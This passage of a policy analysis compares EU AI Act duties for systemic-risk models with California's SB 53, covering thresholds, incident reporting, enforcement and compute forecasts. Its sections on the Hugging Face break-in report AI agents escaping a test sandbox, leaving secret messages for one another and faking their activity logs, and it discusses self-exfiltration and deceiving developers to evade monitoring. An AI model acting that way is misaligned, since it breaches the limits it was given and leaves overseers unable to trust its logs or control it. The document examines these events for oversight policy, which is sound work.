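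The company sets its own threshold in step 1 and judges itself against it in step 4. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended, which was that capability thresholds determine whether a release may go ahead. A lax company and a cautious one can therefore both comply fully with the Code and release very different models. The main check on this discretion is the AI Office's review of the framework.

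The Code sets deadlines that define "undue delay" in reporting incidents. A signatory has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious incidents include the theft of a model's weights and "self-exfiltration", where a model copies its own weights out of the company's control.

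Signing the Code is voluntary. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine because of measures they took under it. A company that doesn't sign has to explain how its measures satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

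### Inference, tools, users and other models

The Act's threshold counts only training compute. Some facts about a running model become relevant later, though mostly as matters for the provider to consider.

| Factor | Automatic entry to the tier? | Criterion for designation? | Role in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, above 10^25 FLOP, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Yes | Possible trigger for extra tests |
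| Inference compute | No | No | Possible trigger for extra tests |
| Access to tools | No | Yes | Source of risk |
| Number of users | No | Yes | Source of risk |
| Copies running in parallel | No | Only as part of "scalability" | Source of risk, as part of scalability |
| Interaction with other AI models | No | No | Source of risk |

The extra tests are lighter evaluations that a provider runs between the full ones. The provider chooses when to run them, and the Code suggests defining the trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or the model's affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do). A provider could therefore retest its model whenever customers' use of inference compute doubles, or retest every three months regardless of inference compute.

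A provider must consider the sources of risk when it works out how harm could happen. Besides those in the table, the Code lists how much human oversight the model operates under, how easily someone could strip out its safeguards, and how the developer releases it. The possible mitigations include techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents, such as ways to identify a model to others and shared communication protocols. A provider that knows its customers run hundreds of cooperating agents therefore has to include that in its assessment, but the Code doesn't set a number of agents that triggers anything further.

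### Enforcement since August 2026

In the year before the Commission could enforce the duties, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, most of which had signed the Code. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these talks are the first tool of choice and will continue, with the formal powers in reserve for when talks aren't enough.

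Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can obtain access to a model and evaluate it, both before and after release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Under Article 93, it can ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, though a recall may not reach every copy. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

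The July 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed many rules for high-risk AI products but left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule. They also gave the AI Office sole supervision of certain AI systems built on general-purpose models, with powers of inspection and penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for continuing breaches, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. When the same company makes both the model and the agent built on it, a single regulator can now examine the two together. When another company builds the agent, national authorities usually supervise the product. Only eight member states had told the Commission of their single point of contact by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

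The AI Office used its new powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models in August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents model providers before the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday, but the two dates could also belong to separate batches.

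One set of requests concerned safety and security, including independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission hasn't named its recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data and hadn't joined the informal dialogues. Mätzler adds that providers in the systemic-risk tier received extra questions on their Article 55 duties. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but a provider of a general-purpose model that ignores one, or answers misleadingly, can be fined up to the full 3 per cent.

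These letters fall far short of an inspection. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. If the tier held 40 models, that would be less than one person per model, while the companies being checked employ large teams. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The Commission has also conceded that outside evaluators are still developing their methods, which may be inconsistent at first, and it plans to allow for this when it enforces the rules.

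The AI Office therefore has reason to rely on tips. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how companies that build products on another company's model can complain that its provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. The AI Office has also opened a general complaints tool and a confidential one for whistleblowers.

The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of incident reporting. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The guidelines list serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model" among the incidents providers must report, which seems to cover an intrusion by a provider's own agents. But the phrase could also mean only attacks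 on the model, and a break-in that did little lasting damage might not meet the separate test of serious harm to people, property or infrastructure.

### A threshold under review

The Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, without a new law, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. In July 2025 it was preparing to brief member states on a change, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

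A year later the threshold hadn't changed. An internal note described by LexisNexis listed the review among the European Commission's priorities for 2026. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that, as of April, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, even though tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months. In May, the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page described the threshold as "currently under review".

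While the threshold stays where it is, each model that crosses it without being among the most advanced gives a small staff more documents to read and puts duties meant for the leading developers on another company. But a higher threshold would also release models just because better ones now exist. France and Germany have said they want to relieve local firms, which has little to do with whether those models are safe. Raising the threshold would be easier to defend if the Commission already had its capability benchmarks, because a dangerous model below the new threshold could then still enter the tier without the Commission having to spot it.

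There is no clear public record of how often the Commission has used its other powers over the tier. Neither Mondaq's account of the first months of enforcement nor the Commission's pages on Articles 51 and 52 mention any designation or accepted rebuttal. Some may still have happened, since a provider's successful rebuttal could easily stay confidential.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of the models in the tier, subject to trade secrets. It is equally unclear whether the Commission has done so. Providers notify the Commission in confidence, so without the list a business choosing between two models has no official way to find out whether either is in the tier.

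## How California's frontier-model law works

California's frontier-model law has the same compute threshold as SB 1047, an earlier bill that failed. State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to cover models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, as Engadget reported in *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in processor time in 2024, so a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 before spending $100 million. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so by 2026 the same sum would have paid for nearly 3 × 10^26. SB 1047's effective compute threshold would therefore have risen without any amendment. SB 53 has no cost condition,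 so its threshold stays at 10^26 until the legislature changes it.

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have demanded much more of developers than SB 53 does. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would have required annual outside audits, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models, put duties on companies that supply computing power, and required developers to be able to shut their models down.

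Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Eight of California's members of Congress had written to him that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical". Newsom (2024) did not go that far in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, and he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected to a threshold based on cost and computation because a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill would hold a large model to strict standards even for the most basic tasks, and that it applied regardless of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

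The complaint about basic tasks is the weaker one, because a model that can help someone build a weapon has that ability whatever its developer sells it for, and a rule based only on intended use would miss it. The complaint about small models is more convincing, but SB 53 doesn't address it. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, with the same threshold of 10^26, so the main change was how much the law requires of developers above it.

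*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, traces SB 53's approach to an expert report on frontier AI policy that the Governor of California released in 2025 (*Governor Newsom taps the nation's top experts for groundbreaking AI report*). Under this approach, companies decide how to manage the risks of their models and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the companies' claims. SB 53 provides for disclosure more fully than for checking, since it gives no agency the power to test a model, which the European Commission has.

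### Who the law covers

SB 53 applies to foundation models, which are roughly what the EU calls general-purpose models. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that only designs proteins, the kind of specialised model Newsom worried about, would probably fall outside the law even at 2 × 10^26 operations.

A foundation model above the 10^26 threshold is a frontier model, and a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training one, even if it never sells anything. A company that keeps its newest model in-house may have no obligations under the EU AI Act and still be a frontier developer in California. The statute also has no provision for losing this status, so on its wording a company that trained one frontier model in 2025 will still be a frontier developer in 2030, however far behind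 its model is by then.

The revenue test for a large frontier developer is $500 million in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. Suppose a start-up that earned $300 million in 2026 begins a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations in March 2027. It becomes a frontier developer in March, and if it releases the model in October, it needs only the short form of the law's transparency report. If it earns $800 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, with no grace period. An identical laboratory owned by a big technology company would have been large from the start, because its parent's revenue counts. Money from investors does not count as revenue, so a laboratory that raised billions but sold very little would not be large.

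Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Selling online access and publishing the weights both count. Lending the model to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation doesn't count. Neither does the developer's own use, so a company can run a frontier model internally for a year without deploying it.

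### The harms that count

Much of the law depends on its definition of catastrophic risk, which AGORA reproduces in its copy of the statute. It is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will play a material part in one of two outcomes from a single incident. One is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", and the other is more than $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property". In that incident the model must also do at least one of the following:

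- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude many harms. Suppose criminals use a model to attack hospitals and cause $2 billion in damage. If a person directed the model closely throughout, the attack had human oversight, so it counts only if the model also evaded someone's control. If a model defrauds two million people of $1,000 each, the total is also $2 billion, but a court would have to decide whether the thefts were one incident or two million.

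The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage to property.

Catastrophic risk is something a developer has to assess in advance. A critical safety incident is something that has happened, which the developer must report. The statute lists four kinds:

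1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without authority, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

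Only the deception category covers a warning sign. The others require that somebody has already suffered harm. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, late amendments narrowed certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm. So a thief who copies a model's weights but hasn't yet hurt anyone with them has not caused a reportable incident in California. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the theft alone is a serious incident. The EU's rule is better on this point, because by the time stolen weights injure someone, the thief may have passed them to many others.

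### What developers must do

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report, published no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model | Website, a way to contact the developer, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, general restrictions on use | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under the framework |
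| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery; tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Nothing further |
| Public statements | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | None about whether it follows its own framework |
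| Safety framework | None | Write one, publish it, comply with it and review it every year |
| Risk from internal use | None | Send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against covered employees, and a clear notice of their rights | An anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns |

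The short transparency report requires little more than what most companies already put on a product page. A developer can comply by including the information in a model card. It can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redaction as far as it can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The most important document under the law is the published framework, in which a large developer explains its approach to ten subjects. These include how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders. Another subject is the risk of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish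 the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

The public sees much less of what happens inside the companies. Companies send summaries of risk from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, another late change recorded in the California Assembly's analysis. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must report on them each year to the legislature and the governor, but only in anonymised, aggregated form.

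SB 53's whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who runs the training cluster may not be one, despite being in a position to know if a run had passed 10^26 operations. An engineer who isn't covered would have to rely on the state's older whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The legislature also dropped contractors from the new protections.

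### Disclosure without a safety standard

SB 53 never forbids a developer to train or release a model. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for a developer's plans and requires only an explanation of whether and how the developer assesses, manages and reduces catastrophic risk. If a large developer's framework allowed it to release a model despite a serious risk, it could find such a risk, publish a summary of the finding, release the model anyway and still comply.

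California can now fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. Before 2026 these frameworks were voluntary promises, and a company that broke one faced some embarrassment. But enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less and to word their frameworks vaguely, since a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development as models approached certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Competition could explain this even if SB 53 played no part. If such a commitment is in a company's published framework, the law requires the company to announce and justify weakening or dropping it, but doesn't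 prevent the change.

The EU's regime is closer to California's than it looks, because signatories of its Code of Practice also set their own thresholds. But the AI Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that SB 53 does not give California.

### Penalties

Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, and only against large frontier developers. A developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or breaching its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation. Legislators cut the cap from $10 million late in the bill's passage. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that revenue,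 while the EU's ceiling for a company with €500 million in turnover is €15 million.

The statute has no rule for counting violations, so a report that is 100 days late might be one violation or 100. If it is one, the penalty could be small enough that a large company would choose to pay it rather than report on time.

A frontier developer with less revenue must still publish its short report and disclose incidents, but it faces no civil penalty under SB 53 if it doesn't. Its covered employees can sue if it retaliates against them, and a court can order it to pay their legal fees.

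### The Hugging Face break-in and the reporting rule

SB 53 had been in force for six months when AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Office of Emergency Services, said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law wasn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

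Most of the definition supports Snow. Accounts of the break-in describe no deaths or injuries and no damage approaching $1 billion, so only the deception category could have applied. That category excludes only evaluations designed to bring out deception of the developer. KQED reported that the exclusion covered OpenAI's evaluation, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure how well the models could hack.

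METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had also left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get round its monitoring, but the incident would still have needed to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is arguable. METR published its findings in late August, after Snow had spoken, so his answer at the hearing shouldn't be treated as a final reading of the statute. The developer also makes the first judgement, because the 15 days run from when it discovers an incident.

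Newsom had feared that a size threshold would miss small, specialised models. The first prominent failure of the law he signed involved one of the world's biggest AI developers. The reporting duty did not cover its models because of how the law defines an incident, so a lower compute threshold would have made no difference.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in because it gave the state several ways to act. The claim is plausible, since the bill applied to imminent threats to public safety as well as completed harm, though Wiener wrote the bill and was running for Congress at the time. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, thought that mandatory audits could have helped prevent such incidents, but neither his claim nor Wiener's can be tested now.

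OpenAI had opposed both bills, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, paraphrased the company as wanting the law "to be amended to expand safeguards".

### An alleged breach and a lawsuit under older laws

Companies' compliance with SB 53 is hard to assess. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. A month later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI might have broken the law with its latest model releases by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If that commitment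 is in OpenAI's framework, failing to keep it could itself be a violation. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model, regardless of their other commitments.

Attorney General Rob Bonta, the only official who can sue for SB 53's penalties, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco.

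The suit relies on older laws. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

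According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also said it has published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. The state has not yet proved its allegations in court.

Bonta can seek more under the older laws than under SB 53. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, while SB 53 provides only for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 allows him to sue under the older laws because its duties add to those under other laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which would also breach SB 53 if those policies are part of OpenAI's framework.

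### Auditors and a proposed "kill switch"

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on outside checks. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety risks, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry and standards for AI auditors, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. SB 53 does not require outside evaluators either. A large developer must disclose how far they took part in its assessments, but it can truthfully report that none did.

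The Hugging Face investigation showed how much a company can limit what outside investigators examine when it invites them in voluntarily. OpenAI gave METR and a second research group, Redwood Research, access to records from only 18 days, 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reported that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. A legal right of access would change those terms, but a registry of qualified auditors would not.

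On 18 September Newsom signed an executive order that told state officials to speed up both auditing laws and to convene experts on further changes. The experts, whom *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) lists, were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and three professors, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Their brief covered four proposals, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026):

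- requiring frontier companies to give an independent verification organisation a place inside their laboratories, where it would carry out regular audits and evaluations;
- having the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that SB 53 requires verified to standards that such an organisation considers adequate;
- advancing the creation of a "kill switch", an emergency shutoff for frontier models, with continuing independent checks that it works;
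- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control like the Hugging Face break-in.

The order itself does not require developers to do any of this. The "kill switch" revives the shutdown duty in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and the audits revive another part of that bill. Officials and experts had until 16 November to make recommendations, and Varona reported two days later that the state had unveiled some. The legislature would have to write the recommendations into law.

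The wider incident definition looks the easiest of the four to adopt because it needs no new institution. It would fix the gap that the break-in exposed and bring in the evidence the rest of the law depends on. Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California must make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

SB 53's updating procedure would not have fixed that gap. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027, cover only three definitions. The department is to keep "frontier model" and "frontier developer" aimed at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" aimed at companies with ample resources. It can therefore propose a different compute threshold or revenue figure, but its yearly task doesn't include the meanings of "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk". Its recommendations go to the legislature and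 are not binding.

### Federal attempts to override state law

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides (preempts) it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. It also bars California cities and counties from adopting separate rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer can then choose to follow that rule instead, in which case breaking it counts as breaking SB 53. The Department of Technology must also align the definitions it proposes with any federal definition, as far as that is consistent with the law's purposes.

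The federal government has so far tried harder to stop state AI rules than to write its own. In September 2025, the month Newsom signed SB 53, the Federal Communications Commission published a notice suggesting it would use its authority to preempt state AI laws. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed the idea that December (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). President Trump issued his order against state regulation the same month.

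An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Congress can override one, and so can a federal agency using powers Congress gave it. Otherwise the federal government has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. SB 53 is therefore still in force. Mission Local reported in its account of the break-in that the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law.

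Ro Khanna, one of the Californians in Congress who opposed SB 1047, said after the break-in that he had no regrets because AI is better regulated at the federal level. Newsom argues that California's rules could serve as the baseline for a national standard. According to Ziosi and colleagues, SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so a federal law that overrode state rules without replacing them would affect at least three states. It would also leave the country without a general requirement that AI companies report dangerous incidents, since Random Lengths News noted that no federal law imposes one.

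## How well training compute picks out the most capable models

A compute threshold can cover models that are far behind the leaders and miss models that are close to them. Neither problem was serious at the end of 2023, because only a handful of models had passed 10^25 FLOP and all of them were near the front of the field. Since then, developers have trained dozens more models above that threshold and some strong models below it.

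### How many models have passed each threshold

The most detailed public list comes from Epoch AI, whose researchers searched major developers' releases, benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. By mid-2025 they had found 33 publicly disclosed models, from 12 developers, trained with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more. They listed another 22 that they thought were below the threshold but might have been above it. They did not count fine-tuned variants separately.

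Only nine of the 33 figures are labeled high-precision. For many of the others, the developer had published too little, so Epoch estimated training compute from benchmark scores. If a model scores as well as others that took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it probably took about that much too. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute is known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the EU threshold, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

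These estimates also can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because Epoch derived the compute from the capability. A fair test has to rely on the minority of models with published training details.

In its larger database, Epoch AI treats even its "Confident" estimates of training compute as accurate only to within a factor of three, so a model listed at 2 × 10^25 could have used anything from about 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25. For "Speculative" estimates the factor is 30. The European Commission's margin of 30 per cent is much narrower, but it applies to companies that have their own logs.

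Much less is public about models above California's threshold. Epoch's list puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though the Claude figure is speculative and its plausible range starts at 5 × 10^25. In September 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch was still that of Grok 4, a model from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows roughly fivefold a year, which would put the largest run of July 2026 at about 2.5 × 10^27. Outsiders can't tell whether developers have slowed down or have stopped publishing enough to reveal larger runs.

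### Forecasts to 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They started from the total computation the world uses for AI. Past training runs implied that this total grows 6.3-fold a year, and a separate forecast based on chip supply implied 3.4-fold. They gave the second figure three times the weight of the first, for a weighted average of 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40 per cent of the total would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

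Kumar and Manning then divided this training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90 per cent of each year's training compute, the next tenfold band down used about 9 per cent, and so on. They assumed that this pattern would continue. They allowed the largest run's share of the year's training compute to range from 5 to 50 per cent, because that share has varied a lot. GPT-3 accounted for 46 per cent in 2020, and the largest model of 2022 for only 15 per cent. The table gives the median of a thousand simulation runs and, in brackets, the range that contained 90 per cent of the results.

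| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

So far the forecast for the EU threshold looks about right. Epoch counted 33 models in mid-2025, roughly halfway between the 23 estimated for the end of 2024 and the 45 forecast for the end of 2025. The median forecast adds 32 models during 2026, which fits Bertuzzi's April report that "tens of models" were expected to cross the threshold within months. Three models have public estimates above 10^26 (Grok-3, Grok 4 and, less certainly, Claude Opus 4), which is the very bottom of the range forecast for the end of 2025. Secrecy could explain this low count as easily as slower growth.

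Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the past, and its ranges contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023. This is weak support because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which include the years they tested. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method, which starts from investment in the largest training run, and projected a median of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. Less and more optimistic assumptions about investment gave about 10 and 80. The median is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both teams used Epoch's database of notable models, so an error in the database would affect both.

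Both forecasts could be higher or lower than the number of models the EU will regulate. Some developers will never offer their models in Europe, and video generators may not qualify as general-purpose models. But the database misses less prominent models, and companies that modify somebody else's model may add to the number of providers. Kumar and Manning noted all of these problems.

The chairs of the group that drafted the EU's safety rules had a much smaller tier in mind. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the systemic-risk duties. The 12 developers on Epoch's list are within that range, at least if all of them sell in Europe. But the duties apply to each model, and the chairs warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. They wanted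 the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, nearly three times the 36 it had when enforcement began.

### What extra compute still predicts

More training compute tends to produce a better model, other things being equal, but it is less clear how often they are equal. Erben and colleagues' study for the Joint Research Centre reproduced a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly went with lower error in predicting text. Studies of benchmark scores find a weaker relationship. Compute is some guide to a model's average score over many tasks, but a poor guide to its score on any particular task.

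The dangers that both laws address come from a model's ability to do particular tasks. A regulator who knows that a model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train can guess that it is a good general assistant, but its ability to help someone make a pathogen depends much more on its training data and fine-tuning.

Erben and colleagues gave the example of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems on which models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 per cent. With well-chosen synthetic data, researchers raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent more compute. A model a tenth of that size reached 63 per cent. But these small models had practised one kind of task, and Erben and colleagues noted that they lacked the flexibility of larger models across subjects. On the existing evidence, broad ability still seems to require a long pre-training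 run.

Late stages of training can also take very little compute. The developers of Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama 3.1, used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP to train it to prefer the better of two answers, which is around 0.001 per cent of the compute behind the model. This raised its average benchmark score modestly, from 58.2 to 61.2, but Erben and colleagues pointed out that similar low-compute techniques can improve specific abilities much more, including ones that matter for systemic risk.

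According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), large improvements to openly available models have usually taken about ten times more training, so anyone who wants a much better model needs roughly the resources to build one from scratch. That was a fair reading of the record for several years. The main reason to doubt that it still holds is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that a Chinese company released with open weights in January 2025.

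### Similar ability from less compute

DeepSeek built R1 from an earlier model, V3, which it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 sends each token through only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. Counting only these active parameters, the Commission's shorthand formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues estimate that the later training that turned V3 into R1 made up about a fifth of the total, which would then be around 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Any unpublished synthetic data would add to this, but would have to more than double the total to reach the EU threshold.

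DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning. Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP includes o1, which its researchers thought had probably passed that threshold, and Aramco Metabrain AI, a model from the Saudi oil company, at 1.1 × 10^25. R1 is not on the list, though very few people who follow AI would consider the Aramco model more capable than R1.

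Smaller models from the leading developers can also fall below the threshold. Epoch's researchers judged that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably all under 10^25, based on the models' size. On OpenAI's own tests, o4-mini was slightly ahead of the full-size o3 in competition mathematics and slightly behind it in software engineering. Developers often make small models by distilling larger ones, and the Commission's rules don't count the larger model's training compute toward the smaller model's total.

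Epoch argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, a less capable flagship model it had released six months earlier. Its explanation was that OpenAI got more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from a bigger pre-training run, though it expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had more processors. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, so this is an informed guess.

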